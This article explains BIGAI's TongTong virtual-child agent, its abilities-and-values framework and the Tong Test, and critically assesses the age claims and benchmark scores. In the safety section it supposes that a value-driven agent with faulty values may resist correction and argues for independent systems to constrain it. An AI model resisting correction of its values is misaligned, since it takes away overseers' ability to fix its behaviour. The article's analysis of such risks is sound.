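# TongTong: Zhu Songchun and BIGAI's plan to reach general intelligence by building a virtual child

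## What are BIGAI and TongTong, and what does the roadmap promise?

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is a non-profit that works toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like breadth. The computer scientist Zhu Songchun founded it in 2020 with state backing and still directs it. Its best-known product is TongTong, a software agent in the form of a little girl who lives in a simulated home. The name comes from *tong* (通), the Chinese word for "general".

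Most companies that pursue AGI train large models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text and often images. They improve these models by scaling, which means adding data, parameters and computing power. Zhu believes large models will never become generally intelligent. His institute is trying to build an artificial child instead. It reports the child's progress as an age, which was 3 to 4 years in 2024 and 5 to 6 in 2025. Later stages of the plan include jobs, robot bodies and simulated societies with billions of members.

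### The institute and its director

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, names the Beijing municipal government and the national Ministry of Science and Technology as BIGAI's backers. Zhu also thanks the Ministry of Education in BIGAI's brochure *迈向通用人工智能* ("Toward General Artificial Intelligence", 2026). Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted some 30 top scientists at BIGAI with degrees from leading American and British universities, several of whom had trained under US government programmes. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes premises for a staff of 1,000 and calls BIGAI the only Chinese AI lab that openly makes AGI its sole mission. Zhu told high-level state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite",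 the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite.

CSET's analysts urge American and allied policymakers to watch the institute closely. They find the project credible because of Zhu's earlier research, his professional network and his openness to other methods. These make competent work likely, but they don't show whether the method can succeed.

BIGAI also has a steady supply of students. Zhu set up undergraduate classes in AGI at Peking University and Tsinghua University in 2021, and since 2023 the institute has trained doctoral students jointly with universities elsewhere in China. BIGAI says that professors and their students explore freely, the institute combines the results into one system, and joint laboratories with companies bring it to industry.

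Zhu started out in computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images. According to The Guardian's 2025 profile *‘I have to do it’*, he was born in 1969 near Ezhou on the Yangtze and studied computer science in Hefei. There he read *Vision*, in which the neuroscientist David Marr set out a mathematical framework for human sight. Zhu wanted to do the same for the whole mind. He went to Harvard in 1992 for a doctorate under the mathematician David Mumford, and later led a prolific AI research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with grants from the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation.

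In August 2020, after 28 years in the United States, Zhu moved back to China. His friend Mark Nitzberg asked whether he was sure. As Nitzberg remembers it, Zhu answered that China was giving him resources he could never get in America, and that this was his one chance to build the system he had in mind.

### "Small data, big task"

Zhu's slogan for that system is "small data, big task". "Data" here means the examples a system learns from, and "task" means the range of things it can then do. An image classifier may need a million labelled photographs just to learn to label photographs. Zhu wants a machine that learns like a four-year-old, who may see a parent mop up a spill once or twice and then, without being asked, fetch a towel for spilled juice or soup in a kitchen she has never visited.

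Zhu is arguing partly against his own earlier work. In *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of a talk for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICLR, he writes that he and his colleagues pioneered the "large data for small tasks" approach at Harvard, Brown and UCLA from the early 1990s. He says he has advocated the reverse since 2010. "Large data for small tasks" suited the image classifiers of that time, which each had one job, but it fits current large models poorly because the same model writes code, translates and answers medical questions.

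*Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026), which Zhu co-authored, includes a requirement that the slogan leaves out. An AGI must handle unlimited tasks, but it must also generate tasks for itself, based on its own values. A program that waits for instructions doesn't meet this definition, however well it carries them out.

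A young child meets all of these conditions after a few years of ordinary home life, so childhood is an obvious place to look for a method. Peng and colleagues also make an argument about the order in which abilities develop. Walking and grasping let a child explore its surroundings, sight guides the hand, and hearing lets the child take in what its carers say. The researchers treat the years from birth to six as the time when a person acquires the basic abilities needed to enter society and learn the rest there.

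Childhood also provides a ready-made scale for measuring progress, because developmental psychologists have recorded what most children can do at each age. Parts of this scale don't suit machines, so Peng and colleagues had to leave out tasks that mainly require counting, memory or calculation, which any computer does easily.

### TongTong's versions and their claimed ages

BIGAI unveiled TongTong in January 2024 at an exhibition in Beijing, where visitors could interact with the agent. Developers could program it to favour tidiness, and it would then straighten a crooked picture frame without being told to, as the South China Morning Post (SCMP) reported in *World’s first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist*. If the frame hung too high, it found a stool. If somebody spilled milk, it found a towel and cleaned up.

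Both scenes illustrate the claim that matters most to Zhu, that the agent sets its own tasks. But a games programmer could script both scenes by hand, and a visitor watching the screen could not tell whether that had happened. A fairer test would put the agent in rooms and situations its developers had not prepared.

BIGAI itself assessed these abilities as those of a child of 3 or 4. According to Science and Technology Daily's *World's First General-purpose Intelligent Digital Person 'Tongtong'* (2024), the age is based on a rating standard and the Tong Test, BIGAI's own system of tasks in a simulated world. Zhu's team had by then published the test's design in the journal *Engineering*. Neither newspaper's account includes TongTong's scores.

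Version 2.0 followed on 29 March 2025 at the Zhongguancun Forum, an annual technology conference in Beijing. Yin, Lu and Li (2025) reported in *World's First General AI Robot Expected to Reach Age-6 Level by Year-End* that it had better reasoning and conversation, more realistic behaviour, and cognitive abilities like those of a child of 5 or 6. Despite the "robot" in the headline, TongTong 2.0 is software. They also reported that BIGAI's researchers expected it to have the full abilities of a six-year-old by late 2025, one of the few forecasts about TongTong that can be checked.

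The ages published that spring do not agree. Global Times (2025) put the new version at age 5 to 6 but the 2024 version at 2 to 3. The newspaper most likely made a mistake, since both earlier accounts give 3 to 4. The difference matters because it turns two years of claimed growth into three. In his conference abstract, Zhu still puts TongTong at the level of a child of 3 or 4, but he may well have written it before version 2.0 came out.

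BIGAI presented TongTong 3.0 at the next Zhongguancun Forum, on 29 March 2026. In *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相*, a report for Science and Technology Daily, He Liang (2026) relays Zhu's statement that three years of work had brought breakthroughs in cognitive, social and spatial intelligence. The agent kept to consistent values over many turns of conversation. It could also learn by searching for material, reading books and watching videos. It trained in an "AI town" with more than a hundred detailed interiors and a city-scale outdoor environment.

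Wu Yu, a BIGAI engineer, told He Liang that the agent displays its reasoning throughout, and that this removes the root cause of the "hallucinations", or confident falsehoods, common in large models. Visible reasoning helps people find mistakes, but it does not by itself prevent them.

He Liang's report puts TongTong's age at 5 to 6, the same as version 2.0 a year earlier. BIGAI repeats the figure in its July 2026 brochure, citing "many comparative tests" that it does not describe. Neither text mentions the forecast for the end of 2025. Version 3.0 may be well ahead of 2.0 within that age range, but if the agent had reached the full level of a six-year-old, BIGAI would have had strong reason to announce it.

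The forecast very probably failed, and a paper by BIGAI's own researchers adds to the evidence. Peng and colleagues write that no agent yet has all the abilities of the "general" stage, which they match to human ages 0 to 6. Their paper appeared in March 2026, the month of the 3.0 launch, and one of the models they tested dates from April 2025, so they finished the work after version 2.0 was public.

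One text does give TongTong's age as six. A September 2025 article in the journal *Science* describes the agent growing from a "curious 3-year-old" into a "more self-assured 6-year-old" that can negotiate for better outcomes. How much weight the article deserves depends on who was behind it. *Science* had already run a piece on BIGAI, "AI gets a mind of its own", on 28 March 2025, the day before version 2.0 launched. That earlier piece was almost certainly sponsored content. BIGAI reprinted it in Chinese and English as *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, and the Chinese text ends with a line, missing from the English, saying that BIGAI and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence supported the article.

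The September article is harder to classify. The PKU-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a sister institute where Zhu is chief scientist, reprinted it as *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025). The reprint has no such line, but its subtitle praises the Wuhan institute, and it quotes only Zhu and a collaborator. It reads like a companion to the first piece, though its status is unconfirmed. BIGAI's 2026 brochure lists both articles as reports by *Science*, alongside the Guardian profile, and doesn't mention support.

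BIGAI has published far more about the Tong Test than about TongTong. BIGAI's *Latest Updates*, a list of milestones for the test, lists papers on it, the launch of its platform and website, and a Beijing standard for testing visual abilities in home settings, in force since 1 September 2026. The public ranking in BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System* shows five leading systems, all large models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. TongTong is not among them, although an agent with the abilities of a five-year-old ought to rank high on a scale built from children's abilities.

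AgentRev, a user in the forum thread *Guardian article on Song-Chun Zhu*, looked for a scientific paper on TongTong, found mostly press releases, and compared the agent to a background character in the computer game *The Sims*. A paper on Zhu's CUV framework, which describes an agent mathematically by its cognitive architecture, abilities and values, later came up in the same thread. Readers can therefore examine the theory, but they have only BIGAI's word for TongTong's claimed age.

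### After age six

Peng and colleagues present GSA (general, specialised and applicable), a scheme for what follows childhood, as a "potential roadmap" and give no dates. In the general stage, tests are meant to show which human age an agent has reached. The specialised stage concerns depth in a single field. Their example is AlphaGo, which beat professional Go players but could do nothing else. They take the distinction from Charles Spearman, the psychologist who divided human ability into a general factor and factors specific to particular domains.

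In the applied stage, an agent has to show that it can work in an industry, and Peng and colleagues want it tested for safety and stability before it is used. Their examples include legal advice, family conversation, car assembly and firefighting. So far they have measurements only for the general stage, from children and four large models.

BIGAI has begun commercial work before finishing the general stage. Under the label of TongTong as a "working person", it lists agents for elderly care, schools, power grids and emergency command, and says it has demonstrations in more than 20 industries. It reports 95 percent accuracy for health monitoring and warnings at a hospital, and 40 percent more efficient lesson preparation across more than 100 schools, but does not describe how these figures were obtained.

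If they are right, useful products already exist even though BIGAI's own researchers say no agent has completed the general stage. Either the products make little use of what makes TongTong special, or a childlike foundation matters less for practical work than the GSA scheme implies. AlphaGo is some evidence for the second explanation, at least for narrow jobs.

The robot branch of the plan depends on the "Tong Brain", which the 2026 Zhongguancun Forum selected as a major achievement on the day of the 3.0 launch. BIGAI describes it as a decision centre joined to a movement-control system. The robot perceives and remembers a scene, works out what the task requires, chooses an action based on its values, and sends that choice to the software that moves its limbs. It then uses feedback from the scene in its next decision.

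In May 2024, BIGAI was already talking about combining TongTong with robots for manufacturing and healthcare, and about creating millions of "digital persons". BIGAI says a company that sells the Tong Brain technology has since raised more than 100 million yuan. That investment shows that some people expect the robots to work, but it is no substitute for testing them in homes the developers have never seen.

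The roadmap ends with societies of agents, which BIGAI orders by size in powers of ten. Up to a thousand agents would simulate a company or a team of people and machines. Communities would need ten thousand to a hundred thousand agents, and very large cities one to ten million. The largest society would have ten billion agents, more than the number of people alive, and BIGAI hopes to use it to study the evolution of civilisations.

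Work on the lower rungs has begun. The Wuhan institute led the development of the Large Social Simulator and released it in October 2024. The simulator draws on anonymised data about 1.18 million people in Optics Valley, a high-tech district of about 200 square miles. The PKU-Wuhan Institute describes layers of agents that represent citizens, companies and schools, and government bodies, each with its own motives and ways of acting. The simulator is meant to let planners and social scientists repeat an experiment that a real city could undergo only once. *Wuhan’s AI Development*, a CSET study (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), presents the city as an alternative springboard to AGI for China.

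Zhu justifies this step by arguing that people are social beings, bound by "invisible contracts", so an agent's mind cannot develop in isolation. That may be true of children. But a simulation of a million citizens can run on very simple agents, as traffic models have for decades, so the size of the simulated population is a poor guide to how much any one agent understands.

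## How are TongTong's abilities and values meant to produce behaviour?

A child who fetches a towel for spilled milk has noticed the milk, wants it gone and knows that cloth soaks up liquid. Zhu's CUV framework separates these into abilities (U) and values (V), which a cognitive architecture (C) uses. *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which Zhu co-authored, gives the fullest account.

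### Skills, values and the part that chooses

U = {u₁, u₂, …, u_N} is the agent's set of skills. Each skill is a function that takes in a scene and returns something useful, such as the names of the objects in it or a path for the arm. Zhu and colleagues call these "potential functions". A skill can be a neural network, and training improves its accuracy. The list of possible skills may be enormous, but at any time the agent can use only those that have passed an accuracy threshold.

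BIGAI's texts define U in two ways, as the agent's skills or as its understanding of physical and social rules. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which introduced BIGAI's test, uses the second definition. Knowing that a tilted cup will spill fits both definitions. Steering a hand towards the cup is clearly a skill, but less clearly an understanding of a rule. The two definitions overlap in practice, because the test also covers vision and motor skills.

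V is a set of value functions, one for each thing the agent cares about, such as health, wealth or peace. He and colleagues sort values into three tiers. V₀ holds the agent's own interests, including safety, satiety and cleanliness. V₊ holds values about dealing with other individuals, such as reputation, etiquette and responsibility, and V₊₊ holds values about the community. Peng, Han and colleagues use five levels instead, from physiological and survival needs through emotional and social values to group values.

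In He and colleagues' account, an agent turns to the higher tiers once it has satisfied the lower ones. People often break this order, as when a hungry parent feeds the children first. The framework can represent such a parent because each agent has its own profile of priorities. But the more these profiles can vary, the less well the order of the tiers predicts an agent's behaviour.

C connects the other two parts. A value selector picks the values that matter most at the moment, and a skill selector picks the skills that could serve them. The "cognitive core" then represents the present scene and a better one, and plans how to get from the first to the second. A hungry agent in a kitchen would select sustenance as its value. It might then use vision to find food, language to read a recipe and movement to open the fridge.

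All three parts change with experience. Zhu and his colleagues express this as a differential equation, d(C, U, V)/dt = Evo(C, U, V, t), and ask when an agent stops developing. They prove, for example, that if the three parts always move "downhill" on some quantity F, F never rises. This is true of any system that moves downhill, and they never specify what F would be in a child or in TongTong. The equations give the theory a precise vocabulary, but the paper contains no experiments to test it.

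### Values and rewards

"Value" already has a technical meaning in reinforcement learning, a method of training an agent by rewarding success. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on if it follows a given policy, or rule for choosing actions. In chess, for example, the value of a position is roughly the chance of winning from it, a number that is useless for any other task.

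Peng, Han and colleagues want V to apply across tasks. For example, an agent may prefer blue to red, tidiness to mess or cooperation to competition, whatever it is doing.

The contrast is weaker than it sounds. A programmer could write a reward for tidiness in every room on every day, and an agent trained on it might behave much like one with V. Peng, Han and colleagues themselves write that both kinds of value drive actions, and that the aim in both cases is to maximise them. The larger difference is that an agent with V has to work out which task would serve its values now. In He and colleagues' version, the agent can then learn the actions through ordinary reinforcement learning.

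### What counts as a task

To describe tasks, the theory first represents scenes as parse graphs, which are diagrams with a node for each object or person and a link for each relation, such as "the pot is on the stove" or "the stove heats the pot". A fluent is a property that can change over time, such as whether a cup is full.

A task is a change from one kind of scene to another. Peng, Han and colleagues write it as

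T = (φ_initial, φ_target), where φ = {s | fᵢ(s) = tᵢ, i = 1, 2, …, k}.

Here s is a state of the world, each fᵢ is a feature of that state, and tᵢ is the value the feature must have. So φ is the set of all states in which the k chosen features have their required values. The definition uses sets because nobody can restore a room to exactly the same state twice. If the task is to fill a cup, the spoon's final position doesn't matter.

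States include what people believe as well as where things are, so telling a friend where the keys are is also a task. Its target is a change in the friend's belief.

Under this definition, any two scenes make a task, so it provides the unlimited tasks that Zhu requires of an AGI. Most of these tasks are pointless, such as moving a spoon two centimetres to the left, so the agent needs values to find the few worth doing.

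### A cup at the edge of a table

Peng, Han and colleagues propose leaving a cup dangerously close to the edge of a table to see whether an agent will move it unprompted. If the agent does, they take this as a sign that it values safety. The scene also illustrates what they call the value-causality-behaviour chain. The numbers that follow and the rule for combining them are invented.

The agent enters a living room. Its vision skills pick out a table, a cup and some tea, and the parse graph records that the cup is on the table and the tea is in the cup. One fluent gives the cup's distance from the table's edge as 1 centimetre.

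Suppose the agent has three values and rates how well the scene satisfies each, from 0 to 1. It rates comfort 0.9, tidiness 0.8 and safety 0.4. Its profile gives these values weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Multiplying each value's shortfall from 1 by its weight gives 0.01 for comfort, 0.06 for tidiness and 0.36 for safety, so the value selector picks safety.

Next, the agent imagines a scene in which safety would score higher. Let f₁ be "the cup is within 10 centimetres of the edge" and f₂ be "the tea is in the cup". Both are true in φ_initial. In φ_target, f₁ is false and f₂ is still true. Without f₂, a broken cup on the far side of the room would also count as success.

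Physics then rules out some of the ways to get there. The cup is 80 centimetres away and the agent's arm reaches 50, so it has to walk first. A shove could tip the cup over, so lifting is better. (Peng, Han and colleagues illustrate this step with a hungry monkey that can't jump two metres to reach a banana and climbs the tree instead.) The agent walks over, lifts the cup and sets it down 30 centimetres from the edge. It then looks again, updates the parse graph and checks whether safety has improved.

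A one-line rule about cups would produce the same behaviour, so the longer chain is worth building only if it also works for a vase, a candle or a sleeping cat.

### What BIGAI has made public

*Say hi to Tong Tong, world's first AGI child-image figure* (Yan, 2024) reports that BIGAI trained TongTong with an operating system, TongOS 2.0, and a programming language, TongPL 2.0. On its website, BIGAI describes TongOS as software that schedules perception modules, combines their results, plans tasks and manages communication between people and machines. TongPL is supposed to become a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation. Programmers would use it to describe tasks, actions, values, logic and uncertainty.

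These jobs fit the theory well. But the descriptions are only a few lines long and omit TongTong's actual values and weights, the data it learned from, and how much of its behaviour programmers wrote by hand.

They also leave open whether TongTong's speech relies on a large language model. *World's First General-purpose Intelligent Digital Person 'Tongtong'*, an article on the Beijing government's website, quotes Zhu as saying that the agent understands people's words, grasps their intentions and offers help when they are busy. Language models also do such things well. This matters because Zhu presents TongTong as an alternative to large models. If its conversation and common sense come from one, part of its intelligence comes from the approach he rejects.

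The implementation that He and colleagues suggest raises a similar problem. They propose building parse graphs with an object detector and a second neural network, both trained on "large-scale labeled datasets", which is hard to reconcile with "small data, big task". Zhu could reply that the data is needed only once, and that an agent that can already see may learn new tasks from a few examples. This is plausible, but BIGAI would have to show it by measuring how many examples each new task takes.

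### Experiments on parts of the theory

At least one value-driven agent from BIGAI, ValuePlanner, does use a language model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Bridging Values and Behavior*, 2026) built it and tested it in TongSIM, the institute's simulator of homes and a town. The language model weighs seven values, proposes goals and criticises its own proposals. A conventional planning program then works out the steps, or proves that the goal can't be reached. The researchers don't present ValuePlanner as part of TongTong.

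Each persona in the experiment is a list of seven weights, w, one for each value. If an action changes the seven values by ΔV, the agent gains w · ΔV, so the same clean kitchen is worth more to a "steward" than to a "hedonist". In one comparison, the two started in the same condition, but the steward cleaned while the hedonist pursued leisure.

Zhang and colleagues ran ten scenarios, with five personas and two starting conditions. ValuePlanner gained 17.1 points of value on average, compared with 11.9 for the best of four rival methods. It also used about 16 kinds of action, while no rival averaged more than 11. All the methods received the same description of the seven values. The gains varied widely, with a spread of about 7 points either side of ValuePlanner's average.

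The researchers also measured how closely the values inferred from an agent's behaviour matched its assigned persona. ValuePlanner scored 0.80 on this measure, while the simplest alternative scored 0.81. So the new design made agents busier and more productive, but did not make their behaviour match their assigned values more closely. A language model scored both measures. To check the value scores, 13 people compared pairs of runs, and their judgements correlated strongly with the model's.

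ValuePlanner's task was easier than that of a child in a real home because it received a complete list of facts about the household and didn't need to perceive anything. It also couldn't revise its rules, for example by discovering that a bowl can serve as a lid. The experiment is good evidence that software can turn stated values into sensible plans, which is the middle of the chain.

A separate study, *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022), examined how a machine might learn a person's values. In it, 135 people played a computer game as the commander of three robot scouts. The scouts had to cross an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles while balancing four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. Only the player knew how much each goal mattered. In each round, the scouts proposed moves, the player accepted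 or rejected them, and the scouts revised their estimate of the player's priorities.

The researchers split the players into three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposals, another also got a brief explanation of each, and the last got a full explanation. The researchers compared the scouts' ranking of the goals with the true one, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated rankings. The correlation was 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. Leaving ties aside, 0.5 means the scouts ordered about three in four pairs of goals correctly.

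That is impressive for a short game in which the players could only say yes or no. Yuan and colleagues also found that full explanations gave players a better idea of what the scouts had learned but did not raise trust, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination in the end.

The game made the scouts' task easier in other ways. They started with a list of all four possible goals, and their learning method assumed that the player was trying to help. Real users may want things that the designers left off the list, and some will mislead a robot on purpose.

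### Do built-in values make an agent safe?

Zhu makes the bolder claim that V can help make AGI safe, not just useful. His ICLR abstract describes morality and social norms as emerging from the CUV framework "as a solution to AGI safety". In *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, an interview for the Chinese news outlet Economic View, Yuan (2025) relays Zhu's view that the Tong Test also offers solutions to safety and governance problems.

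Values are useful because no list of rules can cover every situation and obedience can be dangerous. Peng, Han and colleagues give the example of a small child asking a household robot for sharp scissors. A robot that cares about the child's safety has a reason to refuse, even if nobody wrote a rule about scissors. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) likewise proposes aligning AI through its values instead of through step-by-step instructions. Explicit weights like ValuePlanner's have the further advantage that a developer can read and change them.

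But somebody has to choose the values. He and colleagues recommend "predefining clear values and principles", and they criticise ChatGPT for absorbing conflicting values from its training data and straying from "mainstream societal norms". They don't explain whose mainstream they mean. Their examples of community values are democracy, civilisation and the rule of law, which are all on the Chinese Communist Party's official list of "core socialist values", and the party understands democracy very differently from most voters in Europe. Peng, Han and colleagues want AGI to follow the values of human society rather than those of particular people or organisations, but they offer no procedure for finding out what society's values are, so for now the choice falls to the developers.

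Predefined values may not stay fixed either. In He and colleagues' theory, V grows as the agent gains experience and imitates others, and the feedback that shapes it is ambiguous. An agent could start with values its makers approve of and end up with different ones. If "emerge" means that morality will develop by itself, BIGAI has yet to demonstrate it. ValuePlanner provides no evidence of this, because its agents lived alone. Zhang and colleagues dropped power, tradition and universal care from their list of values, and treated care for others as part of looking after the house.

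Mistakes in learning are a problem even when everyone agrees on the values. In the example of the cup, leaving out one feature of the target made a smashed cup acceptable. Better skills would only help the agent reach the wrong target more reliably. Zhang and colleagues met a milder version of the problem. An agent that gains value from cleaning may go on cleaning a clean table, so they made repeated actions count for less. Yuan and colleagues open their paper with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that anyone who gives a goal to a machine they can't easily interfere with should first be sure it is the goal they really want.

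In the Tong Test paper, Peng, Han and colleagues offer a reply to Zhu's claim when they call it "essential" to build systems independent of the value-driven AGI that regulate the tasks it generates and constrain its behaviour. They are right, because an agent with faulty values will use those same values to judge its plans, so it can't be relied on to notice the fault. It may also resist correction, because changing its values would make it worse at pursuing the ones it has now. An outside check is especially important for an agent that sets its own tasks, since there are no human instructions to review beforehand. The paper doesn't describe how the independent systems would recognise a harmful task, or who would control them.

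## How does the Tong Test give a machine an age, and how sound is the result?

The version of the Tong Test that Zhu's team published in 2023 graded machines by level, not by age. In 2026, two years after BIGAI first announced an age for TongTong, the institute's researchers published the survey that links the test to children's ages. The survey and its accompanying experiment cannot yet support an age as precise as "5 to 6".

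### Six levels

Peng, Han and colleagues rate an agent on five dimensions of ability, which are vision, natural language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning, and on a sixth dimension, value. Each dimension has five levels, which they set by drawing on infants' milestones, AI experts' judgement and the way AI has developed so far. An agent's level in a dimension is the level of the hardest task it can complete there. A full result is six numbers, such as vision 4, language 5, reasoning 3, motor skills 2, learning 3 and value 1.

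Most household jobs need several abilities at once. In the researchers' example, cleaning a table takes vision at level 2, motor skills at level 3, reasoning at level 3 and value at level 2. An agent that succeeds has shown at least those levels. Failure is harder to interpret because it doesn't show which ability was lacking. The imaginary agent above would fail because of its motor skills and values, but an observer who saw only the uncleaned table might blame its vision. To find the cause, testers need other tasks that vary one requirement at a time.

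To test values, they set no goal and watch what the agent does, as with the cup at the edge of the table. They also want a new scene for every run, so that an agent can't pass by memorising a room. BIGAI's simulator can now produce such scenes. It splits existing homes into rooms, joins them differently at the door frames, moves the contents around and swaps some objects for others of the same kind (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *TongSIM*). Professional designers then remove the homes that make no sense.

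Many systems lack abilities they need to take the test unaided; a chatbot, for example, has no arms. The 2023 design includes an adapter that supplies missing abilities from a built-in library of models. This lets testers compare very different systems, but the score then partly reflects how well the adapter works. If a borrowed vision module overlooks a white cup on a white tablecloth, the chatbot loses marks even if its plan was perfect.

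Peng, Han and colleagues compare the rising levels to a child's development, but they don't explain how to turn six levels into one age. Someone would have to decide the age of an agent that talks like an adult but grasps objects like a baby.

### What parents reported

To find out what children can do at each age, Peng, He and colleagues listed 124 behaviours and asked the parents of 343 children aged 36 to 72 months to rate each one from −2 ("cannot do at all") to 2 ("can do fully"). One item asked whether the child would warn a parent who was carrying a pile of books towards a puddle, and another whether the child could tell from a parent's face that the answer was no. The researchers removed careless and ineligible responses, which left 333 questionnaires.

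They then looked for the behaviours that improved most at each age. Opening doors and awareness of the group were among the biggest gains at 3 to 4. Finding patterns improved most at 4 to 5, followed by building with blocks. Number-guessing games and understanding intentions improved most at 5 to 6. In principle, these behaviours form an age scale, so a machine that passes the four-year-old's tasks but fails the five-year-old's would be about four.

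Such a scale works only if it distinguishes children of different ages, and the study's main statistic is a poor guide to whether it does. The researchers report that scores differed by age, with F(2, 369) = 3.88. In a simple comparison of three age groups, the second number in brackets is the number of cases minus three, which implies 372 cases, but the study included only 333 children.

The 372 probably comes from multiplying 124 behaviours by three age groups. The researchers probably averaged the ratings for each behaviour in each age group and treated each average as one case. If so, they showed that the typical behaviour improves with age, as expected, but not how well the questionnaire distinguishes a four-year-old from a five-year-old.

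Age explained about 2 percent of the variation in this analysis. That would be worrying if the cases were children, but less so if they were behaviours, because some behaviours are much harder than others at any age. Still, placing a machine at "5 to 6" requires knowing how much individual children's scores overlap across ages, which this analysis can't show.

The ratings also fell into three clusters (reasoning, movement and social interaction), while the Tong Test has six dimensions. The survey therefore provides no support for the test's way of dividing up the mind, but it doesn't refute it either. Nearly all the children could presumably see and talk, so vision and language had little chance to show up as separate abilities.

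### Eight tasks for four models

Peng, He and colleagues next chose eight tasks for machines: packing a suitcase, working out what buttons do, tidying a desk, choosing a gift, counting objects by category, building with blocks, doing a jigsaw and cleaning a room. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen and Doubao in a simulated home, where each model controlled the figure of a child. Each model attempted each task ten times, with a random variation every time. The researchers marked every attempt by hand from 0 to 10 and added up the marks to get a score out of 100. (The paper's English abstract gives 10 to 15 attempts.)

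The six-year-olds averaged more than 50 on every task. Some of the four models passed 50 on packing the suitcase, but the models scored around 30 on the buttons, desk, gifts and counting tasks, and lower on the blocks, jigsaw and room tasks. GPT-4o was the best of the models on five tasks.

The Beijing standard that BIGAI helped to draft includes an example with the same eight tasks and gives scores for children and two unnamed models. The scores fit the study well and probably come from it. "Model 1" may well be GPT-4o, because it beats "model 2" on five tasks and is the only model to score above 50 for packing the suitcase. It scored 55 on that task, against 52 for the children, and 15 on the jigsaw, against 88 for the children.

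The children's scores rest mainly on what their parents thought they could do, so these comparisons are less exact than they look. If the researchers converted the scale of −2 to 2 evenly to a scale of 0 to 100, a rating of 1, "can basically do it", would become 75. The children's 74 for understanding buttons would then mean that their parents thought they could basically do it, while model 1's 40 means that it earned 40 of the 100 marks available in a simulator. A child may also get a low rating for packing just because a parent always packs the suitcase. The study is therefore weak evidence that a model packs as well as a six-year-old, and the exact size of the gap on the other tasks is uncertain.

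In *General Testing*, BIGAI promises a test in which agents and children perform the same tasks, so that researchers can compare them directly. Peng, He and colleagues built an interface that lets people enter the simulation, but they report no experiment in which children used it. They recognise the problem and suggest observing children in a laboratory or coding their behaviour from videos.

They also acknowledge that they haven't properly measured how reliable their marking is or how much the tasks differ in difficulty. One remedy they propose is item response theory, which places task difficulty and test-takers' ability on a single scale. That would be an improvement, provided that children and machines attempted the same tasks.

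The researchers compared the four models only with six-year-olds and did not give any model an age. To place a model at age three or four, they would also need younger children's results on each task and a rule for combining the eight scores.

### The public ranking

BIGAI's online ranking comes from a related experiment. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on the same eight kinds of task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 24.53 out of 100, and GPT-5 scored 21.54. The top five on BIGAI's website all date from 2025, so the ranking doesn't show how the models of late 2026 would do.

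Sun and colleagues describe this procedure for TongSIM. In most tasks, the model receives an instruction, three camera views joined side by side, and a written list of nearby objects with their names, colours and positions. One example prompt begins "You are a young girl". The model writes down its reasoning and chooses an action from a menu, such as moving forward or picking up a cup. The simulator carries out the action and returns the new view. This repeats until the model declares the task finished or runs out of time.

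The model's task is in some ways easier than a child's. The list of objects gives it much of what a child would have to work out by sight, and it can grasp a handle with one command instead of coordinating five fingers. But a six-year-old has had six years of practice with the same hands, while the model is given only a list of commands for controlling its body, with no training and no separate memory system.

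Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose this bare set-up to measure what the models can do by themselves, and they accept that it may lower the scores. The set-up is sensible for comparing models. It gives weaker support to their suggestion that the models' architecture and training may be inadequate for general intelligence, because it could have caused some of the failures.

Training in the simulator doesn't guarantee success either. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to collect paper balls scattered through several rooms. The agent completed the task in 60 percent of trials, compared with 100 percent for people. It often bumped into furniture, got stuck in narrow spaces or had trouble moving from one room to another.

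Gemini's scores, which average 24.53, also vary widely between tasks. It scored 68 for choosing gifts and 48 for counting objects, but 5 for the jigsaw. The first two tasks require only a written answer, and together they account for 59 percent of its points.

Nobody can convert these scores into ages, because Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested no children or adults and assumed that people could do such everyday tasks reliably.

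### Two sets of scores

The models' results differ too much between the two experiments to justify borrowing the children's scores from the other study. The table rounds the ranking's scores to whole numbers.

| Task | Children, Beijing standard | Model 1, Beijing standard | GPT-4o, public ranking | Gemini 2.5 Pro, public ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a suitcase | 52 | 55 | 8 | 12 |
| Understanding buttons | 74 | 40 | 3 | 3 |
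| Tidying a desk or table | 69 | 30 | 18 | 27 |
| Choosing gifts | 57 | 29 | 46 | 68 |
| Counting objects | 70 | 33 | 32 | 48 |
| Building with blocks | 74 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Cleaning a room | 50 | 24 | 6 | 23 |
| Jigsaw | 88 | 15 | 7 | 5 |

The scores differ sharply on the suitcase and button tasks. Peng, He and colleagues report over 50 for the suitcase and around 30 for the buttons, while none of the 17 models in the ranking scored above 13 and 5, respectively. This gap remains even if model 1 is not GPT-4o, and neither team explains it. Newer models are not the reason, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were tested in both experiments.

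Differences in the tasks and the marking are a more likely cause. For the ranking, models had to find out what the buttons for doors, fans and lights did by trying them, and only correct answers counted. Every model scored 0, 1.67, 3.33 or 5, as would happen if each got between zero and three of 60 attempts right. In the other study, the researchers marked each attempt out of 10, which allows partial credit. They also describe the button task as needing only fairly simple actions.

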